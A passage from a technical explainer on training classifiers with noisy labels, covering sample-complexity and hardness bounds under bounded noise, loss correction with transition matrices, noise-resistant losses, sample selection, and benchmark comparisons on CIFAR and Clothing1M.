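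Learning from one dataset with bounded noise takes about V/(r(1 − 2ρ_max)) labels for an excess risk of r, whether the flip rate is constant or varies below ρ_max. Hanashiro, Shetty and Jaillet (2026) found in *Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning* that noise raises the requirement further when there are several data sources, such as hospitals, that share one Bayes classifier. Without noise, learning a good classifier for each of k sources takes about (V + k)/r labels. With a quarter of the labels flipped, it takes at least about V/r + k · min(1/r², V/r). For V = 1,000, r = 0.01 and 20 sources, this raises the total from about 102,000 to 300,000, ignoring constants. The extra labels are needed to check the classifier on each source, because distinguishing an error rate of 25% from one of 26% takes on the order of 1/r² labels. If the noise varies and the best possible error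 at each source is unknown, the lower bound increases by another k√V/r, about 63,000 labels here.

### The bound for noise-ignorant training

Bounded and Tsybakov noise describe the noisy margin by itself. Zhu and colleagues compare it with the clean margin, using relative signal strength M(x). Their argument starts with an inequality that holds for any classifier f and any κ > 0:

clean excess risk of f ≤ P(M(X) ≤ κ) + (1/κ) × (excess risk of f on the recorded labels).

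Where M(x) is at most κ, a wrong decision by f raises its expected error on clean labels by at most 1. Elsewhere, choosing a wrong class j raises that error by the right class's lead in probability over j under clean labels. This lead is less than 1/κ times the corresponding lead under noisy labels, which is exactly how much the choice raises f's expected error on the recorded labels.

Noise-ignorant training here means choosing the classifier with the fewest errors on the recorded labels. Its excess risk on those labels is at most about √(V/n), so its clean excess risk is at most

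ε + (1/κ) √(V/n),

again ignoring constants and logarithms. Here κ is the cut-off below which the signal counts as too weak, ε is the share of the data at or below it, and n is the number of recorded labels. V is now the Natarajan dimension, which extends the VC dimension to more than two classes.

Under uniform noise, the relative signal strength in the four-group example is 0.6 everywhere, so κ can be almost 0.6 with ε = 0, and the second term is about 1.7√(V/n). Under the concentrated errors, a κ just below 0.24 also gives ε = 0, but the second term rises to about 4.2√(V/n). Matching the uniform bound then takes 6.25 times as many labels, the same ratio as 2,600 to 416. A κ just below 0.96 would reduce the second term to about 1.04√(V/n), but it would exclude groups B and C, making ε = 0.5.

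This choice is awkward because groups with a weak signal can still be learned, though slowly. Zhu and colleagues therefore also study a smoother condition, P(M(X) ≤ κ) ≤ Cκᵃ + ε for every κ. Under this condition, ε covers only the data where the noise changes the favoured class. The best κ shrinks as n grows, and the bound becomes ε plus a term of order n^(−a/(2+2a)), which is n^(−1/4) for a = 1 and approaches n^(−1/2) as a increases. Their estimates of signal strength for CIFAR-10N's "Worst" labels are consistent with this condition.

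The lower bound has nearly the same form. For any training method that uses only the recorded labels, some problem with the same ε and κ gives an expected excess risk of at least the earlier (1 − 1/K)ε plus a constant times (1/κ)√(1/n). The first terms of the two bounds differ by only ε/K, because the lower bound allows for a learner that is given the region with no usable labels and can guess at random there, whereas noise-ignorant training may be wrong throughout that region.

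Noise-ignorant training is therefore nearly optimal in the worst case over all problems with a given ε and κ. These include problems where part of the data has no informative labels, and no correction method can help there. Noise-ignorant training may not be nearly optimal for a particular dataset. For example, when only class 1 flips, correcting for the known rate recovers the right decision in group C.

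The upper bound also depends on two conditions that often fail in practice. The family of classifiers must contain the best classifier for the recorded labels, and the training method must find the classifier in that family with the fewest errors.

### When the family is too small

The earlier example of a classifier that has to give groups A and C the same answer also applies to linear classifiers, which cannot represent every set of decisions. Suppose that four groups of patients have increasing values of one biomarker, and that a linear classifier must separate the classes with a single cut-off:

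| Group | Share of patients | Clean class | Labels that flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 25% | 1 | 40% |
| 3 | 15% | 0 | 0% |
| 4 | 30% | 1 | 0% |

No single cut-off classifies every group correctly. With clean labels, the best cut-off lies between groups 1 and 2. It predicts class 1 for groups 2 to 4 and misclassifies only group 3, which gives an error of 15%. A cut-off between groups 3 and 4 misclassifies group 2, which gives an error of 25%.

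On the recorded labels, the first cut-off has an error of 25%, which comes from the 15% of labels in group 3 and the flipped labels in group 2, another 10%. The second has an error of 15%, all from the unflipped labels in group 2. Training that ignores the noise therefore chooses the second cut-off, to the right of group 3, and the clean error rises from 15% to 25%. This happens even though the majority label is correct in every group and only 10% of all labels are wrong. If the same 10% were spread evenly, the recorded errors would be 22% and 30%, and training would still choose the first cut-off.

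More data cannot correct this, because the second cut-off actually fits the recorded labels better. A more flexible classifier, or a second biomarker that is high only in group 3, would remove the conflict between the groups.

### Why uniform noise is easier to compute with

Even when the family contains the Bayes classifier, finding the member with the fewest errors can take too long. Diochnos gives an example with simple rules that predict class 1 when all of a chosen set of yes-or-no features are present. The most studied case is linear classifiers, which predict from the sign of a weighted sum of the features, ⟨w, x⟩. In the results below, a linear classifier fits the clean labels perfectly, and error means disagreement with the recorded labels. The lowest possible error, OPT, is then the average flip rate.

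Uniform label noise is manageable with two classes because it has the same expected effect on every label. In the 1990s, Blum and colleagues found an algorithm that handles it in time polynomial in the size of the problem. Michael Kearns showed that any efficient two-class method that uses only averages over the data can be adapted to uniform noise. These methods, called statistical query algorithms, include many common training methods.

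This does not extend to class-conditional noise with three or more classes. Diakonikolas, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Query Hardness of Multiclass Linear Classification with Random Classification Noise*, proved that no efficient statistical query algorithm can always reach the lowest error, even with three classes and a known transition matrix. The difficult matrices have one row that is a mixture of the others, as in this example:

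| Clean class | Recorded 1 | Recorded 2 | Recorded 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

Each class is most often recorded correctly, so the Bayes classifier doesn't change. But an even mixture of classes 1 and 2 produces recorded labels in the same proportions as class 3, so a learner has to find the fine structure within the mixture to distinguish it from class 3.

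### How uneven noise misleads convex losses

Most training methods minimise a convex loss, a bowl-shaped function of the weights, instead of the number of errors. Gradient descent can minimise this loss efficiently, but uneven noise can move its minimum to the wrong weights even when a perfect linear classifier exists.

Suppose groups at x = 0, x = 1 and x = 4 hold 25%, 25% and 50% of the data. The first belongs to class 0 and the other two to class 1, so any cut-off between 0 and 1 separates the classes perfectly. Least squares, which has a convex loss, fits a straight line to labels coded as −1 and 1. The learner predicts class 1 where the line is positive. With correct labels, the line crosses zero at x = 0.83, so the learner classifies every group correctly.

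Flipping 40% of the labels at x = 4 and none elsewhere lowers the average label there from 1 to 0.2. The fitted line becomes −0.2 + 0.133x, which crosses zero at x = 1.5, so the group at x = 1 is now on the wrong side although all its labels are correct. Flipping 40% of the labels in every group makes twice as many labels wrong but does not change how the classifier labels any point. It multiplies every average label by 0.2, so the line becomes flatter but still crosses zero at x = 0.83.

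Other convex losses have the same weakness. In *Distribution-Independent PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and Tzamos (2019) proved that for every decreasing convex loss there is a dataset on which minimising the loss misclassifies a share min(ρ_max/(8γ), 1/2) of the examples. All examples lie within distance 1 of the origin, and γ is the smallest distance from an example to the true separator. With ρ_max = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, the share is 25%.

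The proof has two cases, depending on the loss. If the loss penalises errors far more than it rewards correct predictions, flipped labels in a large, distant group can rotate the separator. Otherwise, a distant group can rotate the separator even when all its labels are correct, because the loss keeps falling as those examples get further from the separator.

### An efficient algorithm and its limit

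The same 2019 paper gave the first efficient algorithm for linear classifiers under bounded noise with no assumption about how the features are distributed. It still uses a convex loss, but trusts the result only in part of feature space:

1. Minimise the average of (err(x) − λ) · |⟨w, x⟩|, where err(x) is the chance that the classifier disagrees with the recorded label at x and λ is slightly above ρ_max.
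2. Find a distance from the resulting separator beyond which the classifier's error is at most about ρ_max.
3. Keep the classifier's predictions beyond that distance, and repeat the process on the remaining examples until few are left.

The second step always succeeds. For the true separator, err(x) is the flip rate, which is below λ, so the true separator has a negative loss. The minimum loss is therefore also negative, which requires the classifier found in step 1 to have an error below λ on some examples away from its separator. The final classifier is a list of linear classifiers, each with its own region. Later algorithms return a single linear classifier.

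The guaranteed error is ρ_max + r for any chosen r > 0, which can be far above OPT. Suppose 5% of photographs are blurred and have 40% of their labels flipped, while all other labels are correct. OPT is then 2%, but the guaranteed error is 40% + r. Under uniform noise OPT equals ρ_max, so the same guarantee would be optimal. The result was still a large advance, because before 2019 nobody knew an efficient way to guarantee even 49% error when ρ_max was 1%.

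Later work indicates that no efficient algorithm can do much better in general. *Near-Optimal Statistical Query Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2020) rules out efficient statistical query algorithms with an error below a constant fraction of ρ_max, even when OPT is tiny. *Optimal SQ Lower Bounds for Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2022) raises this lower bound to ρ_max.

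*Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2022) extends the constant-fraction limit to every polynomial-time algorithm, assuming that Learning with Errors, a problem used in cryptography, cannot be solved much faster than by exponential search. The problem is to distinguish slightly inaccurate linear equations with a hidden solution from random ones. The proof turns such equations into a linear classification problem with bounded noise, so an accurate polynomial-time learner would disprove the assumption. The difficulty disappears only when OPT is so small that a training sample large enough to learn from probably contains no wrong labels.

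### Progress since 2025

Recent algorithms reach the same error with far fewer examples. *A Near-optimal Algorithm for Learning Margin Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas and Zarifis, 2025) reduces the number needed from about 1/(γ⁴r³) to about 1/(γ²r²). For γ = 0.1 and r = 0.01, this is a drop from ten billion examples to one million, ignoring constants. The method divides each example's loss by its distance from the current separator, or by a minimum value for examples very close to it, so distant groups no longer dominate.

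*Learning Noisy Halfspaces with a Margin* (2025) independently reached essentially the same result. With unlimited computing time, about 10,000 examples would be enough, but there is evidence that efficient algorithms need a number that grows with 1/r² even under uniform noise. Uneven noise does not make this growth worse, as long as the learner accepts an error near ρ_max.

A similar gap appears when the data change over time. *Efficiently Learning Drifting Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studies the case where the distribution of examples and labels can shift by up to Δ between one example and the next. Its efficient algorithm has an error of about ρ_max + Δ^(1/3)/γ, while unlimited computation would allow about OPT + Δ^(1/2)/γ. When Δ is one in a million, the drift terms are 0.01/γ and 0.001/γ. The paper also gives evidence that efficient algorithms cannot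 avoid the cube-root dependence on Δ, even under uniform noise.

Getting close to OPT requires assumptions about the features or the noise. *A Polynomial Time Algorithm for Learning Halfspaces with Tsybakov Noise* (2020) gets close for a broad family of well-behaved feature distributions. For normally distributed features and a separator that need not pass through the centre of the data, *Learning General Halfspaces with General Massart Noise under the Gaussian Distribution* (2021) gives an algorithm whose running time grows faster than any polynomial when one class is very rare. *Testable Learning of General Halfspaces under Massart Noise* (2026) adds a test of whether the data fit the assumptions, and its guarantee holds whenever the data pass.

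Learning can be easier when noise follows a regular pattern around the boundary than under the worst bounded noise. *Rare-Tail Statistics For Learning Biased Gaussian Halfspaces with Label Noise* (2026) studies flip rates that depend only on the distance from the separator and reach one half on it, so the noise is not bounded. For normally distributed features and a family of such patterns, its algorithm runs in polynomial time even when one class is rare.

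## Choosing a training method

Ordinary training minimises cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the recorded label. Neural networks can fit wrong labels as well as right ones, so most methods for noisy data change ordinary training by adjusting the loss, rewriting the labels, dropping some examples or freezing most of the network. The guarantees for these methods mostly assume that flip rates do not vary with the features, and the methods fail in different ways when the rates do vary.

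### How networks fit feature-dependent errors

Networks usually learn general patterns first and memorise individual wrong labels later, so their test accuracy rises to a peak and then falls. Many training methods rely on this early phase. To test whether this phase still occurs when errors depend on the features, Chen and colleagues trained a network on the clean labels of handwritten digits (MNIST) and CIFAR-10 and averaged its predictions for each image over all epochs. They took the wrong class with the highest average as each image's potential wrong label, then relabelled the images with the highest such averages until they reached the chosen noise rate.

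Networks fitted these errors more easily than uniform flips at the same rate, and their test accuracy peaked much lower. It fell less after the peak because much of the harm had already occurred. On the digits, test accuracy started to fall very early in training.

Final accuracy on the digits was 94.07%, 85.62%, 75.75% and 65.83% at noise rates of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. Each extra ten points of noise lowered accuracy by nearly ten points, so the network was repeating the errors on new images. This happened because Chen and colleagues always gave the selected images a wrong label, so the most common recorded label for such images is often wrong. With 40% uniform noise, the right label is still the most common everywhere. The comparison therefore changes both which images have wrong labels and which wrong class they get. Flips with the same average T but no dependence on the features would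 have been a fairer control.

### Correcting the loss with a transition matrix

If T is known, a learner can adjust the loss so that the errors cancel on average. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (Patrini, Rozza and colleagues, 2016) gives two ways to do this under class-conditional noise. Backward correction replaces the loss for each recorded label with a sum of the losses for all labels, weighted by entries of T⁻¹. Forward correction multiplies the network's predicted probabilities by Tᵀ to get predictions of the recorded label, then applies the ordinary loss.

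Take the earlier process in which class 1 flips at 0.4 and class 0 never does. The rows of T are (1, 0) and (0.4, 0.6), and the rows of T⁻¹ are (1, 0) and (−0.67, 1.67). If ℓ₀ and ℓ₁ are the ordinary losses for labels 0 and 1, a recorded 0 keeps the loss ℓ₀ and a recorded 1 gets 1.67ℓ₁ − 0.67ℓ₀. In group C, 64% of the recorded labels are 0 and 36% are 1, so the average corrected loss is

0.64ℓ₀ + 0.36(1.67ℓ₁ − 0.67ℓ₀) = 0.4ℓ₀ + 0.6ℓ₁.

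This equals the average loss on the clean labels. With forward correction, a network that assigns probability p to clean class 1 predicts a recorded 1 with probability 0.6p. The best fit to the recorded share of 0.36 is p = 0.6. Both corrections therefore lead to the right decision in group C, where training that ignores the noise leads to the wrong one.

Backward correction matches the clean loss for every possible prediction. Forward correction guarantees only that the best prediction is the same, and only if the network is flexible enough to reach it. Forward correction nevertheless did better in Patrini and colleagues' experiments, and they consider avoiding explicit matrix inversion an important advantage. Backward correction can also make the loss negative. If the network gives class 1 a probability of 0.99, a recorded 1 has a corrected loss of 0.02 − 3.07 = −3.05. A network that memorises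 recorded 1s can keep lowering its loss by becoming more confident about them.

Another option is to train as usual and correct the predictions afterwards. In *Robust Classification with Noisy Labels Based on Posterior Maximization*, Novello and Tonello (2025) subtract from each class's predicted probability the rate at which other classes flip into it. In group C, the predictions are 0.64 for class 0 and 0.36 for class 1. Subtracting 0.4, the rate at which class 1 flips into class 0, lowers the value for class 0 to 0.24, so the corrected prediction is class 1. With more than two classes, the method requires all the other classes to flip into a given class at the same rate.

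All these corrections use one T for the whole dataset. Patrini and colleagues call this an approximation, useful for cases such as dog breeds that a non-expert confuses regardless of the photograph. When reliability varies within a class, correcting with even the true average matrix can reduce accuracy. For the process that ruins group D, this matrix gives almost the same corrections as the earlier anchor-point estimate, and accuracy again falls from 0.55 to 0.50. Chen and colleagues found a similar loss on CIFAR-10 with 40% feature-dependent errors, where forward correction reached 71.12% accuracy and ordinary training reached 75.68%.

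Both of Patrini and colleagues' calculations work separately at each x, so an exact T(x) would remove the problem wherever the matrix has an inverse, but T(x) is hard to estimate. In *A Second-Order Approach to Learning with Instance-Dependent Label Noise*, Zhu, Liu and Liu (2020) put the number of unknowns at roughly the number of examples times the square of the number of classes. For CIFAR-100, that is 500 million unknowns with only 50,000 recorded labels. They add that correcting each example with its own rough estimate of T(x) may accumulate errors.

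Even with an exact T(x), backward correction makes training less stable where labels are poor. If labels in both classes flip with probability 0.02, the corrected loss for an example labeled 1 is 1.02ℓ₁ − 0.02ℓ₀. If they flip with probability 0.38, the loss is 2.58ℓ₁ − 1.58ℓ₀, so each random label error in that region has a much larger effect.

The part-dependent matrices described earlier make T(x) easier to estimate by restricting its form. In Zhu, Liu and Liu's comparison on Clothing1M, a version of that method reached 71.67% accuracy, compared with 70.83% for forward correction with a single T and 68.94% for ordinary training.

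### Losses that resist wrong labels

Some losses, including symmetric ones, need no estimate of T. A loss is symmetric if its values for all K possible labels add up to the same constant whatever the network predicts. The standard example is the mean absolute error, 2(1 − u), where u is the predicted probability of the recorded label. Its sum over all labels is 2(K − 1), whereas the sum for cross-entropy depends on the prediction.

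Suppose an image belongs to class y and its label flips uniformly at rate ε. Write L(y) for the loss on the right label and C for the constant sum. The expected loss on the recorded label is

(1 − ε)L(y) + (ε/(K − 1))(C − L(y)) = (1 − Kε/(K − 1)) L(y) + constant.

The noise only rescales the loss, so the best classifier stays the same as long as ε is below (K − 1)/K. If ε varies with x, the scaling factor does too, but this matters only for a classifier that cannot choose its prediction at each x independently.

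Mean absolute error also tolerates uneven flips under some conditions. If the recorded labels at x have shares q_k and the network predicts probabilities u_k, the expected loss is 2 − 2Σ q_k u_k, which is lowest when all the probability goes to the most common recorded label. Minimizing the loss therefore gives the right classifier if the classes do not overlap, the right label is the most common recorded label at every x, and the network can fit every x. Noise-ignorant training succeeds with unlimited data under almost the same conditions. Symmetric losses cannot correct the decisions in groups C or D either.

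Novello and Tonello prove that cross-entropy tolerates uniform label noise, and argue that many earlier papers wrongly concluded the opposite because the loss is not symmetric. With enough data, training with cross-entropy recovers the noisy posterior, and uniform noise does not change which class is most probable.

Cross-entropy and mean absolute error behave differently on finite data. The slope of cross-entropy has magnitude 1/u, where u is the predicted probability of the label, so a label with a predicted probability of 0.01 has 50 times as much influence on the prediction as one with a probability of 0.5. The labels with the most influence are often wrong. Under mean absolute error every label has equal influence, which protects against wrong labels but also makes networks slow to learn difficult correct ones.

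Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Variation-Bounded Loss for Noise-Tolerant Learning*, look for a compromise by measuring a loss's variation ratio, its steepest slope divided by its shallowest. The ratio is 1 for mean absolute error and infinite for cross-entropy. One of their losses is −ln(u + b), whose ratio is (1 + b)/b. They prove that such a loss fully tolerates the noise if its ratio is no larger than the share of right labels divided by the share of the most common wrong label.

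With ten classes and 80% uniform noise, that limit is 0.2/0.089 = 2.25, so any b of at least 0.8 works. Under feature-dependent noise, the condition has to hold at every x, so the most contested x sets the limit. If some photographs have 20% of their labels flipped to a single wrong class, b must be at least 0.33. If others have 45% flipped this way, b must be at least 4.5. A b that large makes the loss almost a straight line, and Wang and colleagues warn that too small a ratio can weaken the network's ability to fit the data. No value of b works where a wrong label is at least as common as the right one.

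Wang and colleagues combined these losses with another noise-resistant loss. On CIFAR-100 with 60% synthetic feature-dependent errors, the best combination reached 54.87% accuracy, compared with 47.42% for the best earlier loss and 24.47% for cross-entropy. The gains were smaller with the human labels of CIFAR-100N, where the corresponding figures were 58.62%, 56.39% and 49.25%.

### Keeping only the examples that look clean

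Sample selection uses the early phase of training directly. If a network learns general patterns before it memorises errors, the examples with a low loss early on probably have correct labels. Co-Teaching, which came up earlier, is the best-known version:

1. Two networks each compute the loss for every example in a small batch.
2. Each network picks the examples with the lowest loss and passes them to the other.
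3. Each network trains on the examples it receives.
4. Over the first epochs, the share of examples kept falls from 100% to one minus the noise rate.

The procedure needs an estimate of the noise rate, and it assumes that most labels in each recorded class are right. It has a further weakness that would remain even if it picked out the correct labels perfectly. Among class p examples, those with a correct label are distributed in proportion to

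P(x | Y = p) · T_pp(x).

Under class-conditional noise, T_pp is constant and cancels, so the correctly labeled examples are representative of their class and only the class sizes change. If class 1 labels flip at a rate of 0.4 and class 0 labels never flip, a perfect selector keeps 60% of class 1 and all of class 0. Class 1 then makes up 0.36/0.76 = 47% of the kept examples in group C, so the decision there is still wrong. Weighting each class 1 example by 1/0.6 corrects it.

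If T_pp(x) varies, a single weight per class cannot correct the distortion. Chen and colleagues argue that when errors cluster near a boundary, the clean examples no longer cover the whole region where their class occurs. That is strictly true only if every label in some part of the region is wrong. Otherwise, that part just has fewer clean examples. If labels flip at a rate of 0.38 in groups B and C and 0.02 in A and D, selecting exactly the correctly labeled examples keeps 62% of B and C and 98% of A and D, so the share of B and C in the training data falls from 50% to 39%.

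Real selectors thin the boundary region much more, because they go by loss and an ambiguous example has a high loss whichever label it gets. Suppose a network has learned the recorded probabilities under this process. In group A a recorded 0 has a loss of 0.04, while in group B a recorded 0 has a loss of 0.65 and a recorded 1 has 0.74. Keeping the 80% of examples with the lowest loss, which is the right number for a noise rate of 20%, has three effects:

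- The selector keeps all the usual labels in A and D, which are 48% of the data, and all the majority labels in B and C, which are another 26%.
- Only 6% of the data is left for minority labels in B and C, so the share of 1s among the kept examples in B is 18%, although the clean share is 40%.
- If the user overestimates the noise rate at 50%, B and C together supply only 4% of the kept examples.

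In the first two cases, the network still makes the right decisions but is far too confident near the boundary. In the last case, the network has almost no data there. Where most labels are wrong, as in group D, selection by loss removes the correct labels first.

*Sample Selection with Uncertainty of Losses for Learning with Noisy Labels* (Xia, Liu and colleagues, 2021) addresses part of this problem. An example can have a high loss because its label is wrong, or because it belongs to an underrepresented group that the selector has not yet chosen. The paper's selection rule averages each example's loss over a number of past epochs, limits the influence of outliers, and subtracts a bonus that is larger for examples selected less often, so that neglected examples are also selected. Once the network has trained on an example, its loss should fall faster if the label is right than if it is wrong.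 Wrongly labeled examples receive the bonus too, so Xia and colleagues start it small and tune it on noisy validation data.

### Averaging the network's predictions

A learner can also keep every example and soften its label. Chen and colleagues' method, SEAL (self-evolution average label), works in rounds:

1. Train a network on the recorded labels and store its predicted probabilities for every training example after each epoch.
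2. Average them over all epochs to get a soft label, which gives each class a probability.
3. Train a new network on the soft labels, and repeat.

The method is based on the observation that a network's probability for an image's true class often rises, sometimes several times, before the network memorises a wrong label. Averaging the predictions over epochs preserves some of this rise. Chen and colleagues model each prediction as a mixture of an ideal label and the recorded one. If the ideal label has an average weight of 0.4, a dog image labelled "cat" gets a dog probability of 0.4 after one round, 0.64 after two and 0.78 after three.

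SEAL doesn't need a transition matrix or a noise rate, but its model assumes that the part of the network's prediction that doesn't come from memorised labels is right on average. This assumption is doubtful when label errors follow a visible pattern, such as construction cranes labelled as birds, because the network may repeat those errors from the first epoch to the last.

On CIFAR-10 with feature-dependent errors, SEAL made almost no difference at a 10% noise rate (91.32% accuracy, against 91.25% for ordinary training). At 40% noise, it reached 82.98%, compared with 78.72% for Co-Teaching and 75.68% for ordinary training. On Clothing1M, it raised accuracy from 69.07% to 70.63%. Chen and colleagues used three rounds on both datasets, which roughly triples the computation needed for training.

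### Correcting for uneven weights

Zhu, Liu and Liu start from how feature-dependent noise changes the weight of each example. They build on peer loss, which is the ordinary loss on an example minus the loss on a random image paired with a random label from elsewhere in the dataset. Under class-conditional noise, the expected peer loss is a constant multiple of its value on clean labels, so a learner can minimise it without knowing the flip rates.

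If the flip rates vary across feature space, so does the multiplier 1 − ρ₁(x) − ρ₀(x). Suppose that the classes do not overlap, and that labels of both classes flip at a rate of 0.02 in one half of the data and 0.38 in the other. The multipliers are then 0.96 and 0.24, so an error in the unreliable half adds a quarter as much to the loss as an error in the reliable half. If two classifiers are each wrong on 10% of all examples, one only in the reliable half and the other only in the unreliable half, their errors add 0.96 × 0.10 = 0.096 and 0.24 × 0.10 = 0.024 to the loss. Training therefore favors the second classifier, although the two are equally accurate.

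Zhu, Liu and Liu show that the distortion consists of two covariances. The first is between the multiplier and the classifier's errors. In this example, each classifier would contribute 0.060 if the multiplier were 0.6 everywhere, so the covariance is 0.096 − 0.060 = 0.036 for the classifier that errs in the reliable half and 0.024 − 0.060 = −0.036 for the other. Subtracting this covariance makes the classifiers equal again. The second covariance is between ρ₁(x) − ρ₀(x) and how often the classifier predicts class 1. It is zero if both classes flip at the same rate at every x.

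To estimate the covariances, the method needs a guess at the right labels:

1. Train a network with a loss that discourages memorising.
2. Keep the recorded label where its adjusted loss is low, and replace it with the network's prediction elsewhere.
3. Compare the resulting labels with the recorded ones to estimate how the flips vary.
4. Train again, subtracting the covariances from the loss.

The estimate for any single example is crude, but the method uses only averages over many examples, which gives it an advantage over correcting each example with its own T(x). If the guesses are perfect, the guarantee covers feature-dependent noise in general, with error measured against the most probable clean label at each x. If the classes are equally common and the guesses are right 90% of the time, the worst-case error in the example above is 24%. Without the covariances, the bound is 120%, which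 is uninformative because the error can't exceed 100%.

Adding the covariances raised accuracy from 38.55% to 43.58% on CIFAR-100 with 60% synthetic feature-dependent errors, and from 73.24% to 74.17% on Clothing1M. For Clothing1M, Zhu, Liu and Liu set the cut-off in step 2 to match the share of correct labels, 61.54%, known from the hand-corrected images. They also report each method's best accuracy on clean test data during training, which a user without clean labels could not identify.

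### How the methods compare

Oyen and colleagues ran four methods, each with its published default settings, on the same networks and the same flipped labels, so the results are easier to compare than figures from separate papers. CleanLab is the software for confident learning, and symmetric cross-entropy adds a noise-resistant term to the ordinary loss. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 40% noise. The three pairs of columns show results when labels flip to the one, two or five nearest classes.

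| Method | One class, class-dependent | One class, feature-dependent | Two classes, class-dependent | Two classes, feature-dependent | Five classes, class-dependent | Five classes, feature-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CleanLab | 83.39 | 82.47 | 86.27 | 84.30 | 86.66 | 86.03 |
| MixUp | 77.77 | 76.14 | 86.33 | 78.30 | 85.01 | 82.48 |
| Co-Teaching | 67.79 | 64.04 | 71.31 | 67.77 | 71.21 | 70.50 |
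| Symmetric cross-entropy | 57.42 | 74.71 | 82.71 | 77.70 | 84.23 | 83.68 |

Accuracy is lower under feature-dependent noise in 11 of the 12 pairs, usually by less than 5 points. The exception is symmetric cross-entropy when each class flips to one other class, where 40% noise is close to the tipping point of 50% and results may be unstable. The choice of method matters more than whether the noise is feature-dependent. CleanLab is the most accurate in five of the six columns, and Co-Teaching is the least accurate in five.

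The ranking does not carry over to CIFAR-100, where MixUp beat CleanLab by 11 to 14 points under feature-dependent noise at the same noise rate. Oyen and colleagues suggest that CleanLab struggles because the model's accuracy is low to begin with, which makes it hard to confidently tell right labels from wrong ones.

Accuracy figures from different papers are much harder to compare. DivideMix, which treats suspected errors as unlabelled images, has an accuracy of 71.13% on CIFAR-100N in a public ranking and 55.2% in Fan and Li's tables. Synthetic errors can also be much easier to handle than human ones. Fan and Li's earlier method, NegScale, reached 80.4% on CIFAR-100 with 40% synthetic feature-dependent errors and 66.3% with the human labels of CIFAR-100N, which have almost the same noise rate.

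### Ignoring the noise on pretrained features

In theory, ignoring label noise is close to the best strategy in the worst case, but ordinary networks trained this way memorise wrong labels. Zhu and colleagues, whose relative signal strength underlies that theory, avoid this by extracting image features from a pretrained network and training only a linear classifier on them with the recorded labels. The wrong labels cannot affect the features, and a linear classifier has little capacity to memorise. They choose the few remaining settings by cross-validation on the noisy labels.

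| Classifier | CIFAR-10N Aggregate | CIFAR-10N Worst | CIFAR-100N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, on raw pixels | 40.73% | 38.43% | 16.61% |
| Linear, on features learned from unlabelled CIFAR-10 images | 91.78% | 87.84% | 57.95% |
| Linear, on features learned from ImageNet | 89.18% | 85.32% | 62.89% |
| Linear, on DINOv2 features | 98.69% | 95.71% | 83.17% |
| ProMix, the best method in the public ranking | 97.65% | 96.34% | 73.79% |

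With DINOv2 features, the linear classifier beat every listed method on CIFAR-100N by more than nine points. It also won on every CIFAR-10N label set except "Worst", where ProMix was 0.6 points better. But DINOv2 learned from a large collection of outside images, so the comparison also reflects that extra data. With features learned only from CIFAR images, the linear classifier was well behind ProMix on all three label sets, so its success depends mostly on the features.

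Later methods had not closed the gap on CIFAR-100N by August 2026. The highest accuracy in Fan and Li's comparison, which omits the linear classifier, is 66.6%.

Ignoring the noise still lowers accuracy. With clean labels, the linear classifier on DINOv2 features reaches 99.25% on CIFAR-10 and 92.85% on CIFAR-100. Its accuracy is 3.5 points lower with the "Worst" labels and 9.7 points lower with the CIFAR-100N labels. Zhu and colleagues also tried noise-resistant losses on the same features. The sigmoid loss, one of these, raised accuracy with the "Worst" labels to 96.66%, ahead of ProMix. On CIFAR-100N, none of the alternatives beat cross-entropy, and the sigmoid loss was 1.1 points worse.

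Fine-tuning the whole pretrained network on noisy labels usually lowers accuracy. For a smaller version of DINOv2, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 96.09% to 98.23% with clean labels, but lowered it from 91.14% to 67.42% with the "Worst" labels and from 72.46% to 64.81% on CIFAR-100N. Fine-tuning on noisy labels helped in a few cases with ImageNet features, mainly at the lowest noise rate, where 9% of the labels were wrong.

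Zhu and colleagues also tested synthetic feature-dependent errors on CIFAR-10. The linear classifier's accuracy was 99.11% at 10% noise, 93.35% at 40% and 74.67% at 50%. The part-dependent method reached 79.01%, 58.62% and 53.98%. Most of that difference probably comes from the features. The linear classifier's 19-point drop between 40% and 50% noise is more informative, because it suggests that even excellent features do not help once the wrong label becomes the most common one for many images.

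### A guide to choosing

The choice of training method depends on the form of the noise, whether good pretrained features exist for the data, and whether someone can relabel a sample.

| Situation | Try first | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained features separate the classes well | A linear classifier on the recorded labels, without fine-tuning | Groups of similar examples with mostly wrong labels |
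| No such features, and the right label is probably the most common almost everywhere | A noise-resistant loss, or averaged soft labels | Slow learning with many classes, or errors that the network learns as patterns |
| Flip rates differ between classes but not within them, and a relabelled sample gives T | Forward correction | A poor estimate of T |
| Flip rates vary within classes, and there are no clean labels | The covariance method | Poor guesses at the right labels |
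| Most labels are wrong in some region | Relabelling that region | Failing to find it |

Small-loss selection is not in the table because it loses the most where label reliability varies most. It suits data with evenly scattered errors, such as random data entry mistakes, and data with enough examples near the class boundaries that losing some does little harm.

A few hundred clean labels can show whether correction is worthwhile, but they are most useful near the boundary. In the earlier audit example, 25% of cats near the boundary and 5% of those far from it are mislabelled, or 7% on average. Suppose all of these are labelled "dog", and 5% of dogs are labelled "cat" throughout feature space. Near the boundary, most recorded labels are then "cat" only where the clean probability of "cat" is above (0.5 − 0.05)/(1 − 0.25 − 0.05) = 64%. The average rates give a threshold of 51%, which would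 suggest that no correction is needed.

The near-boundary rates are wrong for clear photographs of cats, but applying them there does not harm the decisions. About 95% of these photographs' recorded labels are "cat", above the matrix's maximum of 75%, so forward correction predicts "cat" with near certainty. The audit should therefore use most of its labels on examples where a correction could change the decision, and a smaller number to search for regions where the majority recorded label is wrong.

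## Judging a model when the test labels are uncertain too

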